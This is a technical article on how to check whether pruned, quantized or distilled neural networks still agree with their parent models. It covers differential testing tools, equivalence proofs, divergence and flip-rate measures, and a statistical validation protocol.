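A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80 percent of the time when its confidence is 80 percent. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ answers into groups $B_1, \ldots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

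$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{l=1}^{M} \frac{|B_l|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_l) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_l)\bigr|$$

BERT-base had an average confidence of 95.8 percent and an accuracy of 90.1 percent. BERT-Tiny was much less accurate, at 79.9 percent, but its average confidence of 81.0 percent was close to its accuracy. Distil-BERT's calibration was close to BERT-base's. In the larger models that Tropeano and colleagues pruned, calibration usually got worse. This happened in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset for Mistral and Llama, but in only 9 of 16 for Qwen.

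A compressed model that is better calibrated than its parent can still disrupt a system built around the parent. Suppose a developer accepts answers with more than 90 percent confidence and sends the rest to a person. On the sentence task, the developer would send 12 percent of cases for review with BERT-base, 21 percent with BERT-Medium and 56 percent with BERT-Tiny. The developer can measure this from the models' output probabilities, without LIME, SHAP or circuit analysis.

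### When internal checks add something

When developers can write a test for an ability, checking the model's answers is more direct and takes less work than examining its internals. A hundred sentences like the one about Mary and John would have revealed both the reversed circuit and DistilGPT-2's failure. None of these experiments found a compressed model that passed thorough output tests but had internal damage that correctly predicted its failures on new inputs.

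Internal analysis can still help developers decide which tests to write. If a pruned model seems to copy whichever name occurs most often, a developer can add an earlier sentence that mentions Mary several times and see whether the answer changes. This would check the explanation and might reveal errors that the standard sentences miss. Internal analysis may also help find hidden traits or suppressed abilities, which ordinary prompts may not bring out. In those cases the comparison needs a baseline, such as the separately trained network in Liebenwein and colleagues' test of informative pixels.

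Developers who monitor a model by reading its internal signals have to check those signals after compression, even if the model's answers haven't changed. Borobia and colleagues found that an existing autoencoder for Gemma 3 still reconstructed the model's signals well after the pruning method Wanda had removed half of the weights. The autoencoder missed 2.4 percent of the signals' variation, compared with 1.1 percent before pruning. But the pruned model predicted text very poorly, with a perplexity above 34,000, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a feature still has the same meaning. A developer who uses a feature to detect harmful requests, for example, would need to test that detector on labelled requests in the compressed model.

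## Searching for inputs on which the two models disagree

A fixed test set reveals disagreements only on the inputs it contains. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, compared a ResNet-20 with its 8-bit quantized version. The two networks disagreed on only 62 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. But when Tian and colleagues took test images on which the networks agreed and altered them step by step, they reached a disagreement from every starting image, after about 30 attempts on average.

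Searching for inputs on which the two models disagree is a form of differential testing, in which software engineers run two versions of a program on the same input and check whether the outputs differ. The search alters an image, keeps the change if it brings the two models' outputs closer to disagreement, and then makes further changes to the altered image. Nobody has to label the altered images, because the original model serves as the reference for the compressed one.

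### One search in full

CompD, a tool that Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Repairing Deviated Outputs of Compressed Models*, built for image classifiers, works as follows:

1. Run a test image through both networks and note the parent's answer, for example "cat".
2. Measure how much more confident the parent is in "cat" than the compressed network is.
3. Calculate how each pixel affects this gap, and shift the pixels in the direction that widens it.
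4. Limit the shift so that the picture stays recognizable.
5. Save the altered image and repeat from step 2, ten times in all.

If $p(y \mid x)$ and $p'(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the parent and the compressed network give to the parent's answer $y$, each step changes the image $x$ to

$$x + \mathrm{limit}\!\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\bigl[\,p(y \mid x) - p'(y \mid x)\,\bigr]\right)$$

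Suppose the parent gives "cat" 80 percent and the compressed network gives it 70. A few steps later the figures might be 75 and 40, with the compressed network now answering "dog". CompD counts an image as a disagreement only if the compressed network's answer has changed and the parent's has not.

For pruned networks, the search also picks a neuron that is active in the parent but inactive in the pruned network, and favors changes to the image that increase that neuron's value. This step raised the number of disagreements found by 95 for one network (from 1,636), by 112 for another (from 1,305) and by only 4 for the third (from 1,955).

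Li and colleagues tested three architectures on CIFAR-10. They pruned each to 75 percent sparsity and trained it further, and separately quantized each to 8 bits. From 5,000 test images, CompD made up to 50,000 altered ones per network. The last two columns show what happened after a repair step:

| Compressed network | Accuracy, parent → compressed (%) | Disagreements found | Left after repair | New images, before → after repair |
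|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, pruned | 93.12 → 92.78 | 1,731 | 636 | 829 → 533 |
| ResNet18, pruned | 95.80 → 95.80 | 1,959 | 617 | 991 → 477 |
| DenseNet121, pruned | 96.16 → 95.82 | 1,417 | 513 | 617 → 514 |
| VGG11, quantized | 92.90 → 92.78 | 767 | 0 | 389 → 236 |
| ResNet18, quantized | 95.66 → 95.76 | 554 | 0 | 310 → 219 |
| DenseNet121, quantized | 96.16 → 95.16 | 2,751 | 167 | 1,450 → 330 |

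The pruned ResNet18 had exactly the same accuracy as the original, yet the search found 1,959 images on which they disagreed. This count isn't a disagreement rate, because one photograph can contribute up to ten altered versions. There is also no retraining baseline, and further training alone changes some answers, as it did in Zhang's unpruned copy. Running CompD on a retrained but unpruned copy would show how many of the 1,959 disagreements are due to pruning.

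The altered images look almost the same as the originals. The average change per pixel is about 0.03 on a scale from about −2.7 to 2.7, or roughly half a percent of the range. Li and colleagues report that the parent labels all of these images correctly, but the search checks only that the parent's answer stays the same. These parents mislabel 4 to 7 percent of ordinary test images, and if the search starts from one of those, the compressed network's new answer may be the correct one.

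These images also differ from ordinary adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a single network. When Tian and colleagues made 10,000 adversarial images for each of three small digit classifiers, an average of only 19 per classifier made the original and compressed versions disagree.

For the repair, Li and colleagues mixed altered images into the original training data, labelled them with the parent's predictions, and fine-tuned the compressed network at a hundredth of the original learning rate. Accuracy barely changed. The quantized networks then matched the parent on nearly all the images used for the repair, but about a third of the pruned networks' disagreements remained. On altered images not used in the repair, disagreements fell by between 17 and 77 percent.

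Li and colleagues acknowledge that another search with CompD finds about as many disagreements in a repaired network as in an unrepaired one. The repair did make the networks harder to fool. Under one standard attack of medium strength, the pruned ResNet18's accuracy rose from 36 to 54 percent, compared with 41 percent for the parent. This may be welcome, but it doesn't make the pruned network a closer copy of its parent.

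### Searching from the outputs alone

CompD needs to calculate how each pixel affects both networks, which is often impossible once a compressed model runs on a phone. *DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses only the networks' outputs. It makes 1,000 noisy copies of an image, favors those with the smallest gap between the two highest logits, combines their pixels, adds more noise and repeats. It looks for small gaps on the assumption that a compressed network's decision boundaries lie close to its parent's, so most disagreements should be in the narrow strip between them, where this gap is small.

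Xie and colleagues also ran a revealing control. They converted networks to the formats used on Android phones (TensorFlow Lite) and Apple devices (Core ML), with and without quantization. The table shows the percentage of starting images from which the search reached a disagreement within three minutes:

| Network | TensorFlow Lite, converted only | TensorFlow Lite, 8-bit | Core ML, converted only | Core ML, 8-bit |
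|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 15 | 98 | 89 | 90 |
| LeNet-5 | 18 | 99 | 85 | 90 |
| ResNet-20 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On Apple devices, the search succeeded almost as often with an uncompressed network as with a compressed one. Small differences in arithmetic between the two machines may have produced these disagreements. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that compression caused the disagreements, unless the same search succeeds much less often on an uncompressed control, as it did with TensorFlow Lite.

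DFLARE, the program that Tian and colleagues built, makes one altered image at a time by adding noise, changing random pixels or blurring. It keeps the new image if its score is at least as high as the best so far:

$$H(x) = \frac{|p_{\text{parent}}(x) - p_{\text{compressed}}(x)|}{0.001} + \mathrm{new}(x)$$

Here each $p$ is the network's probability for its top answer, and $\mathrm{new}(x)$ is 1 if the two networks' outputs are unlike any found earlier in the search, and 0 otherwise. The novelty term matters mainly when two images produce almost the same gap in confidence. Without it, the search needed 55 times as many attempts on average. DFLARE also favors the kinds of alteration that have raised the score most often, but this reduced the number of attempts by only about 5 percent.

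Tian and colleagues compared two search methods, DFLARE and DiffChaser, on 21 pairs of networks, including pruned, quantized and distilled ones. DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image, after an average of 25 attempts and half a second. DiffChaser needed about 3,640 attempts and 52 seconds. On three large ImageNet networks, DiffChaser found a disagreement within three minutes from only 12 to 21 percent of the starting images. A developer who had used only DiffChaser might have wrongly concluded that the networks agreed near most images.

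For a VGG-16 network, the search took about 6 attempts to find a disagreement with a pruned version, 6 with a distilled student and 26 with a quantized version, although all three were within one percentage point of the parent's accuracy. This suggests that search effort can help developers choose between compressed models. In another test, Tian and colleagues made 13 copies of a VGG-16 and pruned a different layer in each. Accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the original, but disagreements were much harder to find when the pruned layer was near the output than when it was near the input.

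They support this use of search effort by changing 10 to 50 percent of a network's weights at random and showing that disagreements become easier to find as more weights are changed. But this relates search effort to the amount of damage to the weights, not to the number of disagreements on the images a model will be given in use.

All these searches are poor at estimating how often the two models would disagree in practice, because they seek out unusual cases. DFLARE doesn't limit the total change to an image, and its alterations can pile up. In one image it found, a compressed network labelled a great white shark as a marimba. A developer would want to know about a strange new error like this, but people need to check whether the image could plausibly come from a real camera. They also need to check which network is wrong, since DFLARE stops at any disagreement, including one where the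 parent has changed its answer and the compressed network has not.

A repair can do more harm than good if the two networks rarely disagree. Tian and colleagues trained a small classifier to turn a compressed network's probabilities into the original network's answer. For a pruned ResNet-20, it fixed 49 percent of the disagreements but created new ones on 12 percent of the images where the networks had agreed. This looked like a clear gain because the test contained equal numbers of agreements and disagreements. At the same rates in use, the repair would help only if the networks disagreed on more than about a fifth of all inputs. If they disagreed on 10 percent, it would fix 49 disagreements in every 1,000 inputs and create about 110.

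### Disagreements under changed conditions

Developers can also look for disagreements without a search, by applying standard changes to a whole test set. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) did this for quantized networks in *Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment*, measuring accuracy and counting disagreements. They used both artificial changes, such as fog, and natural ones, such as photographs from different wildlife cameras. They did not test pruning or distillation.

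An 8-bit ResNet-50 had the same accuracy as its parent on 8,154 ordinary wildlife photographs but gave a different answer on 326 of them, or 4 percent. Artificially altering the images could increase disagreement sharply. An 8-bit LeNet-1 disagreed with its parent on 14 of 10,000 ordinary digits and on 542 with fog added to the images, though its accuracy on the foggy digits changed by less than one percentage point.

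Hu and colleagues report more disagreements on changed data in 82 percent of their comparisons. Some of these comparisons are unsound because they use counts from wildlife test sets of different sizes. One network had 14,279 disagreements on the changed set, which is more than the number of photographs in the ordinary set. The pattern reversed for the ResNet-20 that they quantized to 8 bits with TensorFlow Lite. It disagreed with its parent on 456 ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but on fewer images under 18 of 19 artificial changes. Hu and colleagues don't explain this reversal, so it isn't safe to assume that every corruption makes a quantized network disagree more with its parent.

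The networks tended to disagree on images where the parent's margin was small. When an image on which they disagreed was paired with one on which they agreed, the first had the smaller margin 86 to 97 percent of the time for ordinarily trained image classifiers. This supports DiffChaser's strategy, but Hu and colleagues also found 226 disagreements on CIFAR-10 with margins above 0.95. A search limited to near-ties could miss such cases, which may surprise users most.

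They also tried to remove disagreements by adding the inputs that caused them to the parent's training data, then retraining the parent and quantizing it again. For the ResNet-50, 445 of 469 disagreements disappeared, but 438 new ones appeared. Retraining creates a new parent with its own near-ties, so fixing known disagreements doesn't necessarily reduce the total.

### Speech and text

Differential testing can also work on models that produce sentences. Tian and colleagues adapted DFLARE to DeepSpeech, a speech recognition system, by changing the speed, pitch, timing and volume of recordings. The search took 6 to 8 attempts on average to make the quantized model's transcript differ from the parent's, as when "assumed" became "summed".

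Written text is harder to alter safely than an image, because a word can't be changed by half a percent as a pixel can. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a program that swaps words to fool a classifier turned "terribly well done" into "terribly considerably perform". A disagreement about that sentence reveals little about normal use. For a language model, it would be safer to change names or numbers in a problem whose answer software can calculate. The search could keep the versions on which the compressed model's probabilities differ most from the parent's. It would also need to ignore harmless differences in wording, or nearly every long answer would count as a disagreement.

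### Proving that two networks stay close

A failed search doesn't prove that two networks agree. Equivalence verification tries to provide that proof for a defined region of inputs $X$, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most three gray levels per pixel. If $f$ is the parent's output and $f'$ the compressed network's, the aim is to prove that

$$|f(x) - f'(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

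Consider a parent with two neurons and two inputs, $x$ and $y$, that each lie between −1 and 1. Pruning removes its smallest weight, 0.1:

$$f = \max(0,\; x + 0.1y) - \max(0,\; y)$$

$$f' = \max(0,\; x) - \max(0,\; y)$$

Analysing each network separately shows that the parent's output lies between −1 and 1.1 and the pruned network's between −1 and 1, which would allow a difference of up to 2.1. Comparing the networks neuron by neuron gives a much tighter bound. The second neurons are identical, so they cancel out. The signals entering the first neurons differ by $0.1y$, which is at most 0.1 in size, and replacing negative values with zero can't enlarge a difference. The outputs therefore never differ by more than 0.1. If the network answers "yes" whenever its output is positive, pruning can change the answer only where the parent's output is within 0.1 of zero.

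ReluDiff, which Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, introduced, carries this comparison through many layers. The difference entering layer $k$ is

$$e_k = (W'_k - W_k)\,h_{k-1} + W'_k\,d_{k-1}$$

Here $W_k$ and $W'_k$ are the two networks' weights, $h_{k-1}$ is the parent's signal from the layer below, and $d_{k-1}$ is the difference already present in that signal. The first term is the new difference that the changed weights introduce, and the second carries forward the difference from the layer below. For each layer, the program calculates a range that must contain the difference. If the final range is too wide, the program splits the input region and tries again until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

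ReluDiff solved 745 of the 842 problems Paulsen and colleagues gave it, while the better of two existing tools solved at most 413. The largest network had 4,096 hidden neurons and about 4 million weights, roughly 1/6,000 as many as Mistral's 24-billion-parameter parent model. For this network, ReluDiff solved all 100 problems when only three pixels of a digit could vary, but 22 when every pixel could vary by three gray levels.

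The compressed networks in these tests had 16-bit weights instead of 32-bit ones, a much smaller change than heavy pruning. The proofs also covered only the score of one chosen class. To guarantee that both networks give the same answer, a proof would have to cover every class, and the parent's top two scores would have to differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, because one score could fall by $\varepsilon$ while the other rose by $\varepsilon$.

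Later work addresses pruning more directly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) considers pruned and retrained networks, and uses confidence to obtain guarantees for large parts of the input space instead of small regions around chosen examples. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of a proof about the parent to check the compressed network. This works better after quantization than after pruning, which can disturb the internal similarities the proof relies on.

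*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) treats missing neurons as neurons that always output zero. It requires the difference to stay within $\varepsilon$ only for a chosen share of the region, such as 99 percent, so a rare exception does not prevent a proof. It also accounts for how much the difference varies across the region, which gives stronger guarantees than earlier formulas.

The guarantees can still be very conservative. In the paper's worked example, the input $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the difference between the networks lies between $0.09x - 0.45$ and $0.03x + 0.40$. The older formula guarantees that the difference stays within 0.5 for at least 13.9 percent of inputs, and the new one raises this to 23.6 percent. But these bounds already imply that the difference stays within 0.5 for every $x$ above about −0.56, which is 78 percent of the range.

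A guarantee for 99 percent of a region doesn't necessarily cover 99 percent of the inputs a model will receive. If every combination of pixel values counts equally, nearly all of the region consists of images with random-looking noise. The photographs that matter to a user could all fall in the 1 percent the guarantee doesn't cover.

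## A validation protocol for a compressed model

A search can show that two models disagree somewhere. A developer who wants to replace the parent model also needs to know how many answers will change in ordinary use, which users the changes will affect and how much harm they will do. To find out, the developer needs suitable measures, a baseline and a test planned before the results come in.

### Measures of disagreement

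Suppose both models answer the same $N$ items. For item $i$, let $a_i$ be the parent's answer, $b_i$ the compressed model's answer and $y_i$ the correct answer. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i [\,a_i = b_i\,]$$

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i [\,\text{exactly one of } a_i, b_i \text{ equals } y_i\,]$$

$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i [\,a_i = y_i \text{ and } b_i \neq y_i\,]$$

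Agreement doesn't depend on the correct answers, so a developer can measure it on unlabelled data. The flip rate requires labels and doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another.

These counts also ignore how close each decision was. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023), a paper on differences between training runs, points out that two models can have similar accuracy and rarely disagree, yet have very different gaps between their logits. Two common measures compare the full lists of probabilities, $p$ from the parent and $q$ from the compressed model:

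$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|$$

Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that has moved from some answers to others. KL divergence depends on ratios, so it rises steeply when the compressed model gives almost no probability to something the parent considered likely. Neither measure settles whether a particular answer changes, as two invented cases with three options show:

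| Parent (%) | Compressed model (%) | TV | KL | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 40, 10 | 40, 50, 10 | 0.10 | 0.022 | Yes |
| 90, 5, 5 | 80, 10, 10 | 0.10 | 0.037 | No |

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, proposed two measures for compressed language models. Label loyalty is another name for agreement. Probability loyalty compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two, $m = (p+q)/2$:

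$$L_p = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)}$$

It equals 1 when the probabilities are identical. Unlike KL, it doesn't depend on which model comes first and never becomes infinite. Xu and colleagues applied both measures to versions of BERT-base that judge whether one sentence follows from another:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Label loyalty (%) | Probability loyalty (%) |
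|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 84.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 45% of attention heads pruned | 80.9 | 87.8 | 85.5 |
| Pruned, then trained on labels | 83.2 | 89.1 | 85.5 |
| Pruned, then distilled from the parent | 84.2 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| Six-layer student, parent's probabilities only | 81.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Rounded to 8 bits after training | 80.7 | 89.6 | 80.8 |
| Trained for 8 bits from pretrained BERT | 83.4 | 89.7 | 88.2 |

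The pruned and distilled model is only 0.3 points less accurate than its parent, but it gives a different answer on 6.7 percent of the sentence pairs. The six-layer student and the model rounded to 8 bits agree with the parent about equally often, but the rounded model's probabilities have shifted much further from the parent's. That shift would matter to a developer who sends low-confidence answers to a person.

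The model in the last row can serve as a rough retraining baseline. It started from the general pretrained BERT, not from the parent trained on this task, so it is roughly equivalent to a separately trained copy of the parent. It disagrees with the parent on 10.3 percent of the pairs, though its 8-bit format may account for some of that. By this standard, pruning followed by distillation produced a closer copy than retraining would have.

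### From probabilities to changed tokens

Published comparisons of language models often report an average KL divergence but not how many answers changed. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied how to estimate the second from the first, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration included pruning with Wanda and SparseGPT, removing layers, several forms of quantization and adding random noise to the weights. Felicio ran each copy and its parent on the same text and checked at every position whether their most probable next tokens differed, which is called a token flip. Because the text was fixed, an early flip couldn't affect later positions.

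The share of tokens that flipped was typically 1.05 times the average total variation (the median across copies), and for 95 percent of the copies it was between 0.89 and 1.29 times. For an average total variation of 0.04, a reader can expect about 4.2 percent of tokens to flip, with a likely range of 3.6 to 5.2 percent.

KL is harder to convert. When compression shifts the logits by a small amount $\epsilon$, the margin between the top two tokens changes in proportion to $\epsilon$, and so does the number of flips. KL is zero when nothing has changed and can't go below zero, so it starts out flat and grows in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. Flips therefore grow roughly as the square root of KL:

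$$\text{token flip rate} \approx \kappa\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The factor $\kappa$ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across pairs of model and text collection, so a KL of 0.01 corresponds to flips on 1.3 to 5.7 percent of tokens. Most of the variation arises because reports give KL averaged over all tokens, and the square root of that average can differ from the average of each token's square root. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, while in another text one token in ten has a KL of 0.1 and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.01, but the average square root is 0.1 for the first and 0.03 for the second, so the second should have about a third as many flips. Math problems resemble the second text, because models are nearly certain of most tokens in a solution.

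KL can mislead someone who compares two reports. Felicio compared pairs of copies that had different parents, were tested on different texts, and had token flip rates that differed by at least 10 percent. In 11 percent of these pairs, the copy with the lower KL had the higher flip rate. With total variation, this happened in 1 percent of pairs. When copies shared a parent and were tested on the same text, KL almost always ranked them in the same order as their flip rates.

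Felicio also wrote down predictions before collecting new data. On computer code, the ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models, but three predictions about KL each failed for at least half of the models. In a second test with three new models, the ratio on code fell below the predicted range for two, clearly for Mistral-Nemo (0.91) and barely for Granite (0.987). No theorem guarantees a ratio near one. Felicio proves that a token can flip only where total variation is at least half the parent's margin, but that condition would allow several times as many flips as the copies had.

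Felicio didn't test the rule on distillation or further training, which is its largest gap. The ratio stays near one partly because the tested methods shift the logits in much the same way as random noise, and training on a teacher's outputs may not do that. For a model that is pruned and then distilled, a developer should count the flips directly. If both models are available, this takes no more computation than calculating KL.

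Flip counts can include meaningless flips when logits are stored in 16 bits, because the top two tokens are sometimes exactly tied. These ties occurred at about 1 percent of positions in a typical case and 6 percent in the worst. Felicio recommends computing the final layer in 32 bits.

A token flip rate also doesn't measure harm. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on math problems. The version pruned by weight size lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the one pruned with Wanda gained 4.8.

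### Preparing the comparison

A full validation has eight steps:

1. Decide what the model is for and how much change is acceptable.
2. Test the finished model, not an intermediate version.
3. Give both models the same items and record the answers in pairs.
4. Measure the retraining baseline.
5. Break the results down by group and by rarity.
6. Add shifted data, long answers and requests that the model should refuse.
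7. Read the negative flips.
8. Keep comparing the models after release.

The tolerances depend on what users rely on. If they need only accurate answers, an equally accurate model that makes its errors on different items may be acceptable. If other software stores the parent's answers or corrects its known mistakes, agreement matters even where the parent is wrong. A system that acts on the model's confidence also needs a limit on how many cases may cross its threshold as a result of compression. Developers should write down these limits before seeing any results, because it is easy to justify accepting a model after it misses one.

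Later processing can remove a property found in an earlier test. When Xu and colleagues attacked BERT by swapping words in its inputs, the original model's accuracy fell to 8.1 percent. The version rounded to 8 bits scored 40.2 percent under the same attack, but only 7.1 percent after further training on labels. In the DiffChaser experiments, converting a model to a phone's format was enough to cause disagreements. The model under test should therefore have gone through every stage of pruning, distillation, instruction tuning and quantization, and should run with the software and prompt template that users will have.

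Both models should get identical prompts and length limits. With random sampling, one answer per model isn't enough, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. The developer can either have both models always choose the most probable token or collect several answers per item. Running the unchanged parent twice shows how much disagreement the test procedure produces on its own. For each item, the developer should record both answers, whether each was right, the parent's margin and, if possible, the probabilities.

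### The retraining baseline

Churn, or disagreement between training runs, depends on the training settings, as Zhang found with unpruned copies. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found churn even among images that the networks classified correctly, and more among those they got wrong. A baseline should therefore use the same breakdown as the compressed model's results.

It should also come from the same test items. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), a paper on predictive models in science, trained ten models for each setting, which gives 45 pairs to compare. The amount of churn depended on which examples had ended up in the test set, while differences between methods measured on the same test set were more stable. (The 45 pairs share ten models, so they carry less information than 45 independent comparisons.)

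If training the parent again takes too much compute, the developer can give an unpruned copy the same further training as the pruned model, as Zhang did. For a distilled student, the corresponding control is a student distilled from an unrelated teacher.

Baselines from other people's work are less useful. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated KL between models from the probabilities they gave to 10,000 texts:

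| Comparison | Typical KL (bits per byte of text) |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs of a 410-million-parameter model | 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

The measured effect of quantization is over four times that of retraining, but the retraining figure comes from one small model and the quantization figures from 50 others. 8-bit quantization also had nearly as much effect as 4-bit, which is odd because it hardly changed any answers in Dutta and colleagues' tests. The shifts pointed in almost the same direction for models of the same type, so they may partly reflect a shared difference in how the software ran the quantized versions.

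The figures also don't match Felicio's. If a token averages four bytes, 0.49 bits per byte is about 1.4 nats per token (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms), while Felicio's typical value for simple 4-bit rounding was 0.11. The two papers estimate KL in different ways and on different texts, so a developer can't take the baseline from one and the compressed model's score from the other.

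### A worked example

Suppose a parent gets 9,000 of 10,000 test items right. After compression, the results are:

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parent right | 8,680 | 320 |
| Parent wrong | 300 | 700 |

Accuracy falls from 90.0 to 89.8 percent, but 620 answers (6.2 percent) change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two models agree on 86.8 to 93.8 percent of items, depending on how many of the 700 items they both get wrong have the same wrong answer.

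McNemar's test checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance. It ignores the 9,380 items on which both models were right or both wrong. If compression had no overall effect on accuracy, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the imbalance in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{320-300}{\sqrt{620}} \approx 0.8$$

An imbalance this large in either direction would occur about 42 percent of the time by chance, so there is no sign that overall accuracy has changed.

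Now suppose that 400 of the items come from one group, such as speakers with a particular accent. In this group, the compressed model loses 40 correct answers and gains 8. Accuracy falls by 8 points, and $z = 32/\sqrt{48} \approx 4.6$. A difference this large would occur by chance about four times in a million. On the other 9,600 items, the model loses 280 correct answers and gains 292, so accuracy across all 10,000 items falls by only 0.2 points.

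Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the parent got 340 of the group's items right and the compressed model got 308, treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of items would give a $z$ of only 2.9.

The baseline shows how much of this is due to compression. Suppose the developer also trains three full-size copies of the parent:

| Model compared with the parent | Lost, all items | Gained, all items | Lost, group | Gained, group |
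|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model | 320 | 300 | 40 | 8 |
| Retrained copy 1 | 255 | 245 | 12 | 11 |
| Retrained copy 2 | 270 | 262 | 15 | 13 |
| Retrained copy 3 | 248 | 257 | 11 | 14 |

The copies flip 512 answers on average, so retraining alone would account for most of the compressed model's 620 flips. In the group, however, the copies lose about 13 answers and gain as many, whereas the compressed model loses 40 and gains 8. A developer who looked only at the total flip rate would have seen a modest excess over the baseline and missed the group's losses.

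### Ruling out a loss that matters

A $z$ of 0.8 doesn't prove that accuracy is unchanged. A small enough test will rarely find a significant difference, however bad the model. Non-inferiority testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the loss is at least as large as the tolerance, and accepts the compressed model only if the data rule this out. The usual way to do so is to calculate a 95 percent interval for the change in accuracy:

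$$\frac{c-b}{N} \;\pm\; 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/N\,}}{N}$$

For the full test, the interval runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.3. The compressed model passes if the tolerance is a loss of 1 point and fails if it is 0.5. With 1,000 items and the same rates, the interval would extend to a loss of 1.7 points, and the model would fail at both tolerances. For the group of 400, the interval is a loss of 4.7 to 11.3 points.

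The number of items required depends on the flip rate $f$ and the tolerance $m$. If losses and gains balance exactly, the test needs at least

$$N \approx f\left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2$$

At a flip rate of 6.2 percent and a tolerance of 1 point, that is about 2,400 items. Losses and gains rarely balance exactly, so a model as accurate as its parent would need about 4,900 items to pass four times out of five. A model that changes few of its parent's answers needs fewer items to validate than an equally accurate one that changes many.

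### Many groups and very rare failures

If a developer checks 50 groups at the usual threshold of 0.05, two or three will look harmed or improved by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of groups, which gives 0.001 here. The p-value for the group in the example is still well below that. Holm's less strict version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Felicio used Holm's version to check whether any of the nine kinds of compression departed from the common relation between KL and flips, and only layer removal did.

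For small groups, these corrections can make harm impossible to detect. With few flips, an exact calculation should replace $z$. Even if every flip is a loss, a p-value below 0.001 requires eleven flips, so a group of ten items could go from all right to all wrong without reaching that threshold. The long-tail account predicts the most damage in rare groups, so a developer should collect more examples of them and treat a suspicious result in a small group as a reason to gather new data rather than as noise.

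Non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if the developer requires every group to pass. A group whose true loss equals the tolerance has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing, however many other groups there are. But requiring every group to pass makes it easy for a harmless model to fail. If each of 50 groups had an 80 percent chance of passing and the results were independent, all 50 would pass about once in 70,000 tries. The developer should choose a limited number of important groups in advance and make each large enough that a harmless model is likely to pass them all.

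Some serious failures never occur when the parent is tested. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. This falls to 5 percent when $r$ is about $3/n$, so a test with no failures rules out higher rates with about 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a model that receives a million similar requests a day could still give 3,000 dangerous answers a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

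The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Ten rewordings of one request provide less evidence than ten different requests. A clean result also does not show whether compression raised the failure rate, since the parent's rate could be anywhere between zero and the same limit.

### Shifted data, long answers and refusals

To test on shifted data, the developer needs the same items in ordinary and altered form. The developer can then subtract the loss on the ordinary items from the loss on the altered ones, as Liebenwein and colleagues did in their tests. Differential testing can add more unusual inputs, but the disagreements it finds belong in a separate list.

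The developer should test long answers separately, because pruned models can do well on multiple choice and still fail at writing. Besides checking correctness, the developer should count answers that never end, break a required format or call the wrong tool. If each model attempts every problem 100 times, the developer should average the attempts for each problem and then compare the averages. Treating the attempts as independent would count 20 problems as 2,000.

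Refusal tests have to include both harmful and harmless requests, because a compressed model may refuse too rarely, like the distilled chat students, or too often, like the pruned smart-home models. The developer should also run these tests with and without the prompt template.

When an ability is hard to test from a model's answers, such as one that unlearning has suppressed, circuit checks or a small amount of further training may reveal a difference between the compressed model and the original.

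### Reading the changed answers and monitoring

In the worked example, a person could read all 320 negative flips in a day or two. Some will be harmless, for example because the label is wrong. Others may be much worse than the score suggests, such as when the compressed model gives a wrong drug dose and the parent gave a correct one.

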